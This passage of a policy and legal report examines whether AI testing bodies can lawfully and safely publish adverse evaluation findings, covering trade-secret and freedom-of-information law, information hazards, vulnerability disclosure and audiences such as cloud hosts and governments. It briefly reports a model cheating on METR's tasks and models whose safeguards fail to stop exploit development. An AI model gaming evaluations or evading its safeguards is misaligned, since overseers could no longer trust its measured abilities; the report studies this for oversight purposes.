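| 179 of 179 (100%) | 14% |

The last row is hard to believe because some flaws have no known fix. The top row is also unlikely because companies do not usually announce every repair. The truth is probably somewhere between them, but the count does not show where.

AISI's reports show how strict the definition is. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own initiative before AISI published, so the restriction would presumably not count as a response. The two companies' statements about the August incident presumably would not count either, because they announced no change to a model. Anthropic's later analysis of Mythos 5 fell outside the study period, and an analysis alone would not have qualified anyway.

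Even the 25 documented responses do not prove that publicity worked, because a developer that learned of a flaw in private might have fixed it whether or not the tester published. The sample also mixes government bodies with academics and private evaluators, who may not have intended to press companies to act, so 86% is not an estimate of how often companies ignore AISI in particular.

Governments did not make up for the companies' silence. Casper and his colleagues found some documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of these cases involved binding action. Developers therefore seem to have had little to fear from a published finding beyond the publicity. The low number of government actions is stronger evidence of this than the 86% figure, because a binding order usually leaves a public record and is easier to trace than a software repair.

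The researchers recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. A testing body could adopt part of this without a new law by publishing the date it told the developer about a problem, the developer's answer, and the result of a second test after the repair. The second test would be the hardest to arrange because the developer would have to give the testing body access again.

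## Trade secrets and confidentiality in AI test results

A testing body needs the right to disclose what it learned during a test in order to publish a bad result, or even the date it told the developer about one. The developer may object that the information is secret. This objection is very strong for some kinds of information and weak for others.

### What exactly is secret?

American courts have often used a definition under which a trade secret is information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who do not know it. The owner must guard the secret, and loses the right to it once the information is public. For an AI test, the definition gives roughly these results:

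| Information | Developer's trade-secret claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Very strong | A competitor could run or copy the model |
| Training methods and data | Strong | They are expensive to develop, and a competitor could reuse them |
| Design of the safeguards | Strong | Competitors could copy it, and attackers could get around it |
| Test questions | None, if the testers wrote them | The secret belongs to the testers |
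| Scores and transcripts | Moderate before release, weak afterwards | Customers can run their own tests on a released model |
| The bare conclusion that the model is dangerous | Weak | It tells a competitor almost nothing about how to build the model |

A regulator can usually write a useful warning without mentioning weights, training methods or the design of safeguards. Raw test data can reveal some of this information, though a percentage score is much less likely to. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that testers who see the probabilities a model assigns to possible words may be able to work out its size and architecture.

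Testers keep their questions secret because a model trained on them would score well without being more capable. The data company Scale AI worked with the American testing centre, CAISSI, on a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 models and reported that the best got roughly 67% right, but withheld the data.

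The conclusion of an AI test, without the supporting details, is a weak candidate for trade secret status, but it may still be confidential. If the model is unreleased, publishing the conclusion reveals that the model exists and roughly how capable it is, and a competitor might launch its own model sooner in response. US law also protects this kind of confidential commercial information, a much broader category than trade secrets.

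### The Trade Secrets Act

An American official would probably worry first about criminal law. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021), better known as the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose certain business information in ways "not authorized by law". Violators face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and lose their jobs.

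The act covers information that "concerns or relates to" a firm's trade secrets, processes or operations, including what an official learns from "any examination", so it can cover a test result even if officials ran the test themselves. According to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived Department of Justice manual, prosecutors must prove that the employee knew that agency policy, a regulation or the law forbade the disclosure. An official who publishes on the advice of agency lawyers therefore faces little risk of prosecution, but ignoring a confidentiality clause carries a real risk.

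The leading case on the exception for authorised disclosures began with a car company's staffing records. As a government contractor, Chrysler had to report on the make-up of its workforce. In 1975 a defence agency told the company that it would give outsiders the reports on a Delaware assembly plant, relying on Labor Department rules that favoured disclosure. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that those rules did not authorise the release. The decision matters to a testing body for three reasons:

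- **The head of an agency cannot simply approve a disclosure.** The act applies to official decisions as well as to leaks.
- **A regulation can authorise disclosure, but only with backing from Congress.** The statutes behind the Labor Department's rules dealt with matters such as discrimination and government purchasing, not with publishing business secrets. The department had also skipped the public comment that binding rules require. An agency's general power to manage its own records is not enough.
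- **The firm can go to court before publication.** It cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act itself, but it can ask a judge to review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act.

A developer that can point to a breach of confidentiality therefore has a better chance in court than most firms that sue over an accurate press release. However, Chrysler was trying to protect its own documents rather than stop a one-sentence announcement.

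Officials can share results within government more easily than they can publish them. A legal opinion in the Knight Institute's *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* concluded that the law authorised a housing finance regulator to give other federal financial regulators proprietary information from the firms it supervised. The same reasoning might let a testing body share a bad AI test result with other agencies even if it could not publish the result.

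### Freedom of information

A journalist might request the result under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", which includes a company. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler* that the exemptions allow agencies to withhold information but do not require them to.

For decades, many courts treated commercial information as confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (Gorsuch, 2019), a dispute over a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount individual stores took in food stamps. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether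 the assurance is necessary.

To qualify for Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, AI developers no longer have to show that disclosure would help a competitor. They need only show that they keep the information private and, perhaps, that the government promised to do the same. This change may also widen the Trade Secrets Act, because the federal appeals court in Washington held in 1987 that the act covers at least everything the exemption does.

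A testing body's score may not count as information obtained from the developer. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), an appeals court in New York ordered the central bank to release details of its emergency loans, reasoning that the bank had not obtained information about its own lending from the borrowers. A testing body could similarly argue that it produced the score itself, even though the developer supplied the model. The developer would reply that the score describes something only it could supply. The argument for disclosure is stronger for a bare conclusion than for a transcript full of the model's output.

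### Results from joint research

A different rule applies if the access agreement is a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract under which a federal laboratory and a company share staff, equipment or other resources. Section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code bars the laboratory from disclosing trade secrets or confidential information it obtains from the company.

The section is more flexible about information that the joint work produces. If the information would have been confidential had it come from the company, the laboratory's director "may" protect it for up to five years and exempt it from freedom of information requests. The laboratory can therefore publish a test score unless the agreement prevents it. But a director who wants to keep the company's goodwill can lawfully withhold the score for five years, which is longer than most AI models stay on the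 market.

Scale's partnership with CAISSI is an agreement of this type. The published accounts of the developers' access agreements do not state whether those agreements are too.

### When disclosure takes property

The U.S. Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as property. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data to get its pesticides registered, and objected to a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disclose the data.

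The answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed over each set of data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law provided | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about disclosing safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | An express guarantee of secrecy for trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | Notice that EPA could disclose safety data | No |

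The same test result could therefore be Monsanto's protected property if submitted in 1975 and open to the public if submitted in 1979. A company that hands over data under a promise of secrecy can reasonably plan its business around that promise. If the law already provides for publication, the company knows that selling its product will mean disclosing the data, and it can decide whether to go ahead.

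The Court was less convincing about the years when the law did not address disclosure. It reasoned that a pesticide manufacturer should have expected disclosure because the government had long regulated the industry. Justice O'Connor objected in a partial dissent that the industry was just as heavily regulated after 1972, yet the Court protected data from that period. An AI developer could add that its own industry has no such history of regulation, so it should get more protection than Monsanto did when the law does not address disclosure.

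Even a successful takings claim would not stop publication, because the usual remedy is compensation afterwards. That compensation might also be small, because the Court explained in a footnote that a company's loss counts only if competitors gain from the secret, not if customers leave because the data show that the product is harmful. Suppose a warning costs a developer $200 million, with $180 million lost because worried customers leave and $20 million lost because a competitor learns how advanced the model is. Only the $20 million could be a taking. The Constitution is therefore a much smaller obstacle to a warning than the Trade Secrets Act.

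### Britain and the European Union

English law protects confidential information that one party gives another in circumstances that imply a duty to keep it secret. The recipient can defend disclosure by arguing that it was in the public interest. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), two former employees gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on a breath-testing machine the police used to catch drunk drivers. The Court of Appeal allowed publication because people might have been wrongly convicted. AISI could make a similar argument about a dangerous model, but it would be less persuasive if ministers or the developer could deal with the danger privately.

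Two exemptions in Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 matter most. Section 41 covers information that a public body obtained from someone else and could not disclose without a breach of confidence. AISI's own scores may fall outside it because AISI produced them itself, much the same reason as in the Federal Reserve case. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose disclosure is likely to harm commercial interests, but the public body must still release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

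The EU's AI Act relies less on the developer's consent. The European Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a provider that refuses access. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so it needs publicity less than AISI or CAISSI does. The Commission's voluntary code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not say what that means in practice.

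Article 78 of the act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply it to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information they obtain, including source code. The act does not specify that the Commission will publish its evaluation results, so compulsory access does not by itself determine what the public may learn.

Companies in the EU cannot keep information secret merely by calling it confidential. In *PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice let the medicines regulator release a report on a clinical trial because the company had not shown specifically how disclosure would harm it. An AI developer would probably also find it difficult to show specific harm from the release of a one-line conclusion about its test results.

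### What is public about the access agreements

Much of the American law depends on what the government promised, and the public knows very little about those promises. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda giving the US centre access to their new models, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. In May 2026 Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the Commerce Department had since renegotiated both to reflect its own directives and President Trump's AI action plan. These accounts describe what the centre may test but don't mention what it may publish.

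The White House's unpublished testing framework is even less open. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that the framework was final but did not disclose how it would measure models or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

The terms that would decide whether the centre could issue a warning therefore remain unknown:

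- whether it may publish a result without the developer's consent
- whether the developer may read a draft first, and whether it may delay the text or remove parts of it
- whether the agreement treats the government's own scores as the developer's confidential information
- whether secrecy ends when the developer releases the model
- whether there is an exception for an urgent danger
- whether the developer may end access because of something the centre published

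Pre-publication review is useful if it lets a developer point out factual errors and details that would help attackers. It becomes a veto if the developer can also object to the conclusion or take as long as it likes. Even a short delay can matter, because testing often happens just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A two-week review would have taken longer than the test. An agreement could give the developer five days to mark trade secrets and leave the conclusion to the testers.

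### One sentence about an unreleased model

Suppose an American testing body wants to publish a single sentence, stating that a named developer's unreleased model crossed the body's danger threshold for cyberattacks. It has the model under a voluntary agreement, and the developer objects. The body's lawyers would work through these points:

1. **The agreement.** If it lets the body publish conclusions, the developer has already consented and most of the other problems disappear. If it promises to keep results secret, publication breaks the promise. Suppose that it protects "confidential information" without mentioning results.
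2. **The Trade Secrets Act.** The developer argues that the sentence relates to its operations because it reveals an unannounced product. The body needs authority from Congress, and an executive order that created a testing programme would not be enough. A statute that tells the body to publish its research would help, but a court would still have to decide whether Congress meant to include confidential findings about a named company.
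3. **Freedom of information.** The body replies that its own staff reached the conclusion, so Exemption 4 does not cover it. If that is right and no other exemption applies, the act requires the body to release the conclusion to anyone who asks, and the law has therefore authorised the disclosure. But the body learned from the developer that the model existed, and that part of the sentence may be exempt.
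4. **Joint research.** If the agreement falls under section 3710a, the body may publish what the joint work produced, but not confidential information that came from the developer. The sentence contains some of each.
5. **The lawsuit.** The developer asks a judge to block publication while the court considers these arguments. Even a short delay could last until the model is on sale.
6. **Compensation.** The developer claims that the sentence took its property. Most of its loss comes from worried customers, so the claim is weak.

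The body has a reasonable case, but few officials would want to test it in court when breaking the statute can lead to prison. They would probably ask for the developer's consent instead. If the developer has already announced the model, the body's case is much stronger, because its statement no longer reveals an unknown product.

If Congress required developers to submit powerful models for testing before selling them, it could copy a clause from the pesticide law that makes information about the "objectives, methodology, results, or significance" of any test available to the public. The pesticide clause still protects manufacturing processes unless EPA finds that disclosure is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. An AI version could protect weights and training methods in the same way. The pesticide clause covers only products that EPA has registered at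 some point, so drafters would have to change it to make sure it covers models before their release.

Such a clause makes the sentence much easier to publish. Congress has authorised the disclosure, so the Trade Secrets Act does not forbid it. The developer knew the conditions when it submitted the model, so it has no reasonable expectation of secrecy and, under *Monsanto*, probably no claim for compensation. It could still argue in court that the sentence goes beyond the clause, but the clause expressly covers bare test results.

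The developer's best remaining argument would be that Congress cannot require companies to give up trade secrets in order to sell an ordinary product. The Supreme Court gave this view some support in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, when it confined *Monsanto* to the sale of hazardous goods. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), an appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made public the ingredients of each cigarette brand, even though the state had announced the policy in advance. But the AI developer would lose only control over a one-sentence conclusion, not a recipe like those the cigarette companies stood to lose. The developer would also have difficulty presenting a model that had just crossed a danger threshold as an ordinary product.

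## Whether a warning about an AI model helps people who would misuse it

A testing body could do harm by publishing a warning, even if it has the legal right to do so. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it.

Most product warnings are unlikely to help anyone cause harm deliberately because they concern accidents, such as the injuries to children that prompted the warning about Peloton's treadmill. An AI testing body, however, often has to warn about deliberate misuse. If it announces that a model is very good at breaking into networks, banks can strengthen their defences, but criminals who read the same announcement learn which model to try.

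Some information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, is dangerous in itself. A warning about an AI model usually creates what Bostrom calls an attention hazard instead. An attacker has to search through countless ways to do harm for a good one, and a warning can shorten that search even when the facts are already public. Bostrom did not estimate how common such harms are or weigh them against the benefits of openness.

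### The objection and the replies

The case against publishing rests on four claims:

1. People who would misuse the model do not already know what it can do.
2. They learn something usable from the warning.
3. They can obtain the model.
4. They gain more from the warning than defenders do.

Attackers usually already know which models are good at hacking, because developers advertise the ability. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the model's files for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws and reported that it scored 84.5% on a public test, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Trade journalists also publish comparisons, such as eWeek's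 *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, which draws on tests by outside security firms.

A warning helps an attacker less if publicity about the models, such as public scores, has already narrowed his search. Suppose only one of 20 models is good enough for him, and he needs a week to try each. He will take 10.5 weeks on average to find it. A warning that names the model cuts this to one week, saving him 9.5 weeks. If public scores have already narrowed the field to three, he needs only two weeks on average, and the warning saves him one.

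Developers are also fairly open about tests related to weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* All three companies had published scores on chemical and biological tests, but none gave sample questions or fully explained how it had drawn out the model's abilities.

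But developers do not advertise safeguard failures, which may matter more to a misuser than a few extra points on a test. These failures are also especially embarrassing for the developer, so the warning with the most leverage may also help attackers most. The risk is smaller if almost every model has the same weakness. The National reported that the campaign group Tech Against Terrorism found nearly all of the 134 models it tested gave at least some help with planning attacks. The group has an interest in the result because it promotes its own test, but if the result is roughly right, an attacker would learn very little from a warning that named one of those models.

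Attackers also need access to the model. The public cannot misuse an unreleased model, and the developer can use the time before launch to strengthen its safeguards or limit who gets it. A foreign intelligence service might try to steal the model, but it could often identify the same target from the developer's own announcements. Once a closed model is on sale, an attacker needs an account, and the developer can monitor or block that account. A warning is therefore safest before release, when the developer has the most options but publishing one is legally hardest.

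Whether a warning helps defenders more than attackers depends on what defenders can do with the information. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts to break into company networks and 10% succeed. If a warning prompts 10% more attempts, the number of successful attacks still falls as long as the success rate drops below about 9.1%. Companies can plausibly achieve that by installing updates and tightening access. Biological weapons are a harder case, since nobody can install an update against a new pathogen. A warning about them would have to reduce the risk mainly by getting the model's developer to improve its safeguards or delay release.

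### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, because people can keep copies and run them on their own machines. The developer cannot monitor those users or close their accounts. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, Z.ai's earlier model, CAISI (2026) noted that users who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

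Attackers can easily obtain an open-weight model, so withholding a warning protects the public only if attackers would not otherwise have noticed the model. A warning after release also comes too late to change the released version. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026, a month after Z.ai had released the weights. By then, the assessment was mainly useful for helping defenders prepare and putting pressure on Z.ai over its next model. Four weeks later, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, but nothing in the announcement connects that decision to CAISI's report.

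The testing bodies were quicker with Kimi K3. Its developer, Moonshot AI, released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July and updated in August, reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws). When it came out, Moonshot still had four days to postpone publishing the weights. The best time to warn about an open-weight model is before its weights are published, because the developer can still act and misusers cannot yet remove the safeguards.

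Open-weight models also give testing bodies a reason to publish findings about closed ones. Open-weight models trail closed models by several months, and AISI treats that gap as time for defenders to act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Defenders cannot use that time if nobody tells them what the closed models can do.

### How much a warning needs to reveal

A testing body can choose how much detail to publish:

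| Level of detail | Example | What an attacker learns | What everyone else gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| General concern | "We have concerns about this model" | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, since nobody knows what to do about it |
| Named risk area | "This model gives strong help with attacks on networks" | Which model to try | Defenders know what to protect, and customers know what to ask the developer |
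| Score with a comparison | "It took over our test network in 6 of 10 attempts, and its closest competitor in 3" | How much better it is than the alternatives | Customers can judge how serious the problem is and whether the next version is safer |
| Reproducible method | The exact prompts, tools and settings | Possibly a set of instructions | Other testers can check the result, and the developer can find the fault |

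A warning gets most of its leverage from naming the risk area and giving the score. A developer can easily dismiss a vague statement, which may also make attackers curious. Bostrom points out that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire because an adversary infers that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

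Publishing a method that defeats a model's safeguards is much riskier than publishing one that only measures the model's ability, because anyone can copy a prompt that gets around a safeguard. ExploitBench, one of the tests AISI and CAISI ran on Kimi K3, is a public set of 41 known flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses, so attackers gain little from learning that the testers used it.

A score is harder to interpret when a testing body withholds its method. In OpenAI's report on its o3 model, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice version of a virology test. Reed and colleagues report that when the test's designers required the models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers who saw only the first result would have seen no progress from o1 to o3. A testing body can avoid this problem by describing a test's format without publishing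 the questions.

A testing body can also ask someone else to check the sensitive part. Reed and colleagues gave a developer credit for information it said it had withheld for security reasons if a third party vouched for that information. A testing body could similarly give its full method to the developer and to a second government's testers, then publish the score with a statement that the second team had reproduced it.

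### How software researchers disclose flaws

Computer security researchers have had to weigh similar risks for decades, and many of them follow a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, describes the usual steps:

1. A researcher privately tells the software's vendor about the flaw, directly or through a coordinator.
2. The vendor gets a fixed period, often 90 days, to prepare a fix.
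3. The details become public, usually together with the fix.

A disclosure deadline gives a researcher who reports a flaw leverage over the vendor, because the researcher can publish the details once the deadline passes, even if the vendor ignores the report. Since 2021, China has banned researchers from publishing details before a fix is available, so a vendor there has less to fear from delay.

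AI testing already follows part of this procedure. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. But unless AISI has set a deadline for publishing its own account, the developer largely controls when and how prominently the vulnerabilities are made public.

### Does disclosure speed up fixes or attacks?

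There is decent evidence that disclosing software flaws speeds up fixes. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors responded faster to flaws that had gone through CERT/CC, an established coordinator, perhaps because they valued its analysis. A testing body with a good technical reputation might also get faster responses.

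The security company Kenna and the Cyentia Institute reached a less encouraging conclusion after studying 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. Releasing exploit code before a patch was available did not make companies hurry, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, and it gave attackers an average advantage of 47 days, according to Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?*. Kenna acknowledged that the released code may instead have helped antivirus companies detect attacks that were already happening. The two results may also differ because of how much detail was released. Announcing that a flaw exists puts pressure on the vendor, but publishing a working exploit adds much more to the danger.

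Attackers certainly read disclosures. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, summarise earlier measurements:

- Among 18 flaws that attackers were already using in secret, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times after disclosure.
- Of 75,807 recorded flaws, 3,164 (about 4%) had public exploit code. The median time until that code appeared was two days, but the mean was 91 days.
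- For 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 that attackers went on to use or were already using, the average time to exploitation was five days.

The first and third of these results cover only flaws that attackers exploited, so they exaggerate the danger of an ordinary disclosure. Mosk instead looks at all public flaws, of which attackers exploited only about 1% within two or three months. He studied the firms that Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview. These firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese firms without access, and took no longer to fix flaws. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not rise, and the share they exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

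This supports disclosure that comes with a fix. But Anthropic chose which firms got access, the Chinese firms were under different disclosure rules, and Mosk could not see whether users had installed the patches. We can also learn little from his result about warnings issued when no fix exists.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Developers often cannot patch a dangerous ability out of a model. Skill at attacking networks comes largely from skill at programming, which the developer wants to keep. The developer can add filters, restrict access or delay the release, but the ability remains in the model. If nobody knows how to remove it, waiting 90 days for a fix before issuing a warning would only keep defenders uninformed.

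A failed safeguard is much more like a software flaw than a dangerous ability is. The developer of a closed model can fix the safeguard on its own servers and protect every customer at once, whereas a software vendor has to wait for users to install its patch. Private notice to the developer, with a deadline, therefore suits safeguard failures, but a testing body can publish a general score for a dangerous ability without waiting for a fix.

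Ninety days is also too long when a model has not yet launched. If testers discover a failed safeguard a week before release, the public will have been using the model for 83 days when the deadline expires. It would make more sense to set the deadline at the launch date and extend it only if the developer delays the launch or is about to finish a repair.

### The security case for halting US reports

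The American centre's public reports were halted in June 2026, reportedly amid fears that AI models would be misused. That risk is a reason to worry about the models, but it justifies withholding the reports only if they would help people misuse the models. Neither Gizmodo nor Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carried the original Wall Street Journal story, quotes an official claiming that the reports would.

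The centre's later publications do not fit the misuse explanation well. About a month after the halt, it published its GLM-5.2 assessment without a British partner, so the exception was not limited to joint work. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments both warned that the model's safeguards let it help users develop exploits. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, and no developer could cut off people who misused it. If officials mainly feared helping attackers, they had more reason to withhold the GLM-5.2 assessment than a general score for a closed American model.

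Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers a better argument for secrecy. The column suggests that early testing could give the US government a head start in offensive hacking and in defence, which it would want to keep private. That would explain why officials might withhold findings about American models while publishing those about Chinese ones. But this is a reason for the government to keep its findings from rival states, and it is much weaker once the developer has launched the model and advertised its scores.

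The secrecy also covers information that would not help an attacker. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose the results of reviews under the White House's testing framework, or even whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that five Democratic senators asked the administration in August to explain its policy on access to advanced models in an "unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary". Test results could follow the same format, with the risk area and score in the public part and the method in the annex. The officials halted the reports instead of separating out the sensitive material, so the risk of helping attackers can only partly explain their decision.

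## Who would act on a warning about an AI model, and why they would believe it

A developer may ignore a testing body's public warning even if it is lawful and gives attackers no help. The warning creates leverage only if somebody the developer depends on reacts. This table ranks nine possible audiences by the evidence that they acted on a safety problem with an AI model in 2025 or 2026. The speeds are rough estimates.

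| Audience | What it could do | How quickly | What it would need to know | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign governments | Block the product | Days | That their own residents are being harmed | Strong: two countries blocked Grok |
| Cloud hosts | Delay, limit or drop the model | Days to weeks | Which safeguard fails, and how easily | Good: Microsoft limited Grok 4 |
| Government buyers | Keep the model off their systems | Weeks to months | Whether it meets purchasing rules | Mixed: some officials held Grok back, others bought it |
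| Legislators | Ask questions, pass a law | Days for a letter, years for a law | Who is at risk, and what the firm knew | Weak: mostly letters and criticism |
| Developers' own staff | Protest or resign | Days | That managers knew and went ahead | Weak: a petition on a different issue |
| Insurers | Charge more or refuse cover | Usually at the yearly renewal | How often losses would occur, and how large | Weak: concern about AI in general |
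| Business customers | Switch supplier | Weeks to months | Whether the fault affects them, and whether competitors do better | Indirect |
| Investors | Sell shares or withhold funding | Minutes to months | The effect on sales and regulation | Indirect: studies of other industries |
| Consumers | Stop using the model | Minutes | One clear instruction | Indirect: warnings about other products |

### The Grok cases

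The three best-documented cases all involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, so they may not be typical.

In January 2026 people were using Grok to make sexually explicit fake images. Indonesia announced on 10 January that it would restrict access, and Malaysia acted within two days. They were the first countries to do so, according to *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026). In two replies to Malaysia's regulator, X, Musk's social network, had relied on users to report bad images. The regulator found this inadequate and kept Grok blocked until X had effective safeguards, Marketing-Interactive (2026) reported. Musk announced that month that only paying customers would be able to use the image tools, though the blocks may not have been the reason.

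Both governments could discover the problem without laboratory tests because anyone could see the images. A foreign minister would find it much harder to confirm that a model could help criminals attack hospitals, and would have to trust whoever ran the test.

In August 2025 Microsoft responded to "ugly" results from testers who attacked Grok 4 by offering the model to selected customers of its Azure cloud service instead of launching it fully, according to Çıtak (2025), in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*. Microsoft later opened the model to all Azure customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*, so the restriction only delayed xAI's full launch on Azure. Cloud hosts are a promising audience for a warning because their engineers can check it and the companies can act without waiting for a new law.

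American officials disagreed about Grok. In 2025, after it had produced antisemitic answers, it was missing from USAi, a site where federal employees try out AI models. The General Services Administration, which runs the site and negotiates purchases for federal agencies, told FedScoop that a model's absence did not mean it had been excluded. That September, the government cleared Grok for use across federal agencies despite objections from some Democrats in Congress and dozens of advocacy groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*.

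The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that a classified National Security Agency (NSA) review in November 2024 found security concerns with Grok that other models did not share, which deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using it. According to the same article, a GSA team later sent senior officials a report on Grok's safety failures, and the model stayed off USAi. The Pentagon still approved Grok for classified settings, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*.

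The Pentagon had other reasons to want Grok. xAI had agreed to let the military use its models in all lawful scenarios, which Anthropic had refused to do. A buyer may believe a safety finding and still decide that something else matters more. Published findings could make that decision harder to defend. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that, under the administration's own guidelines, a model meets purchasing standards only if its developer has demonstrated robust safety testing that the public can verify.

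In each of these cases, the decision-makers relied on private test results or on harm they could see for themselves, not on a published result from a government testing body. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models also followed a private report from an Amazon researcher.

### The other audiences

Legislators have asked questions about AI safety and criticised particular models, but the Belfer study found only one case of binding government action among 211 adverse findings. A warning could still influence a law that legislators are already drafting.

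A developer's own employees can react quickly to a warning and are expensive to replace. In early 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a petition urging their companies to keep the same limits on military use as Anthropic. The petition was about a policy rather than a test result, but it shows that employees will challenge their managers in public. The study of workplace safety press releases also suggested that employers mainly feared their own workers' reactions.

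Insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to decide on these requests quickly. An insurer that does not cover AI losses has little reason to act on a warning about a dangerous model. If it does cover them, it could require a fix before renewing the policy, but it would need an estimate of likely losses, which a test score does not provide.

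Business customers could pressure a developer by switching to a competitor. The National reported that Tech Against Terrorism, which promotes its own safety test to such buyers, claims that "informed buyers move companies faster than rules do". Investors would probably respond to what customers and regulators do, judging by the share-price studies of other industries.

Consumers can switch chatbots in a minute, and the fall in Tylenol use after President Trump's briefing shows how fast people respond to a simple instruction, even one based on poor evidence. But few warnings about AI models would be that simple. Consumers can't do much, for example, with a warning that a model is good at hacking.

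### Why anyone would believe the warning

Most of these audiences can't repeat the test. To believe a warning, they have to accept three things:

1. **The body is competent.** It tested a relevant version of the model properly and interpreted the result correctly.
2. **The body is independent.** Nobody with a stake in the result controlled what it found or published.
3. **The body would also have published a good result.**

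Developers have already published criteria they could use to challenge a tester's competence. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks testers to report the model's settings and tools, how much computing power they allowed, and how they checked for cheating and faulty questions. These details can change a result substantially. When the evaluator METR tested GPT-5.4, the model appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After METR stopped counting successes in which the model had cheated, the estimate fell to about six hours.

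Anthropic similarly warned in November 2026 that scores can depend on whether a question is multiple-choice and how its answers are arranged, as Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The two companies' advice is sound, though both have an interest in making test results look uncertain. If a testing body reports everything on OpenAI's list, the developer will have less to object to when the warning is issued.

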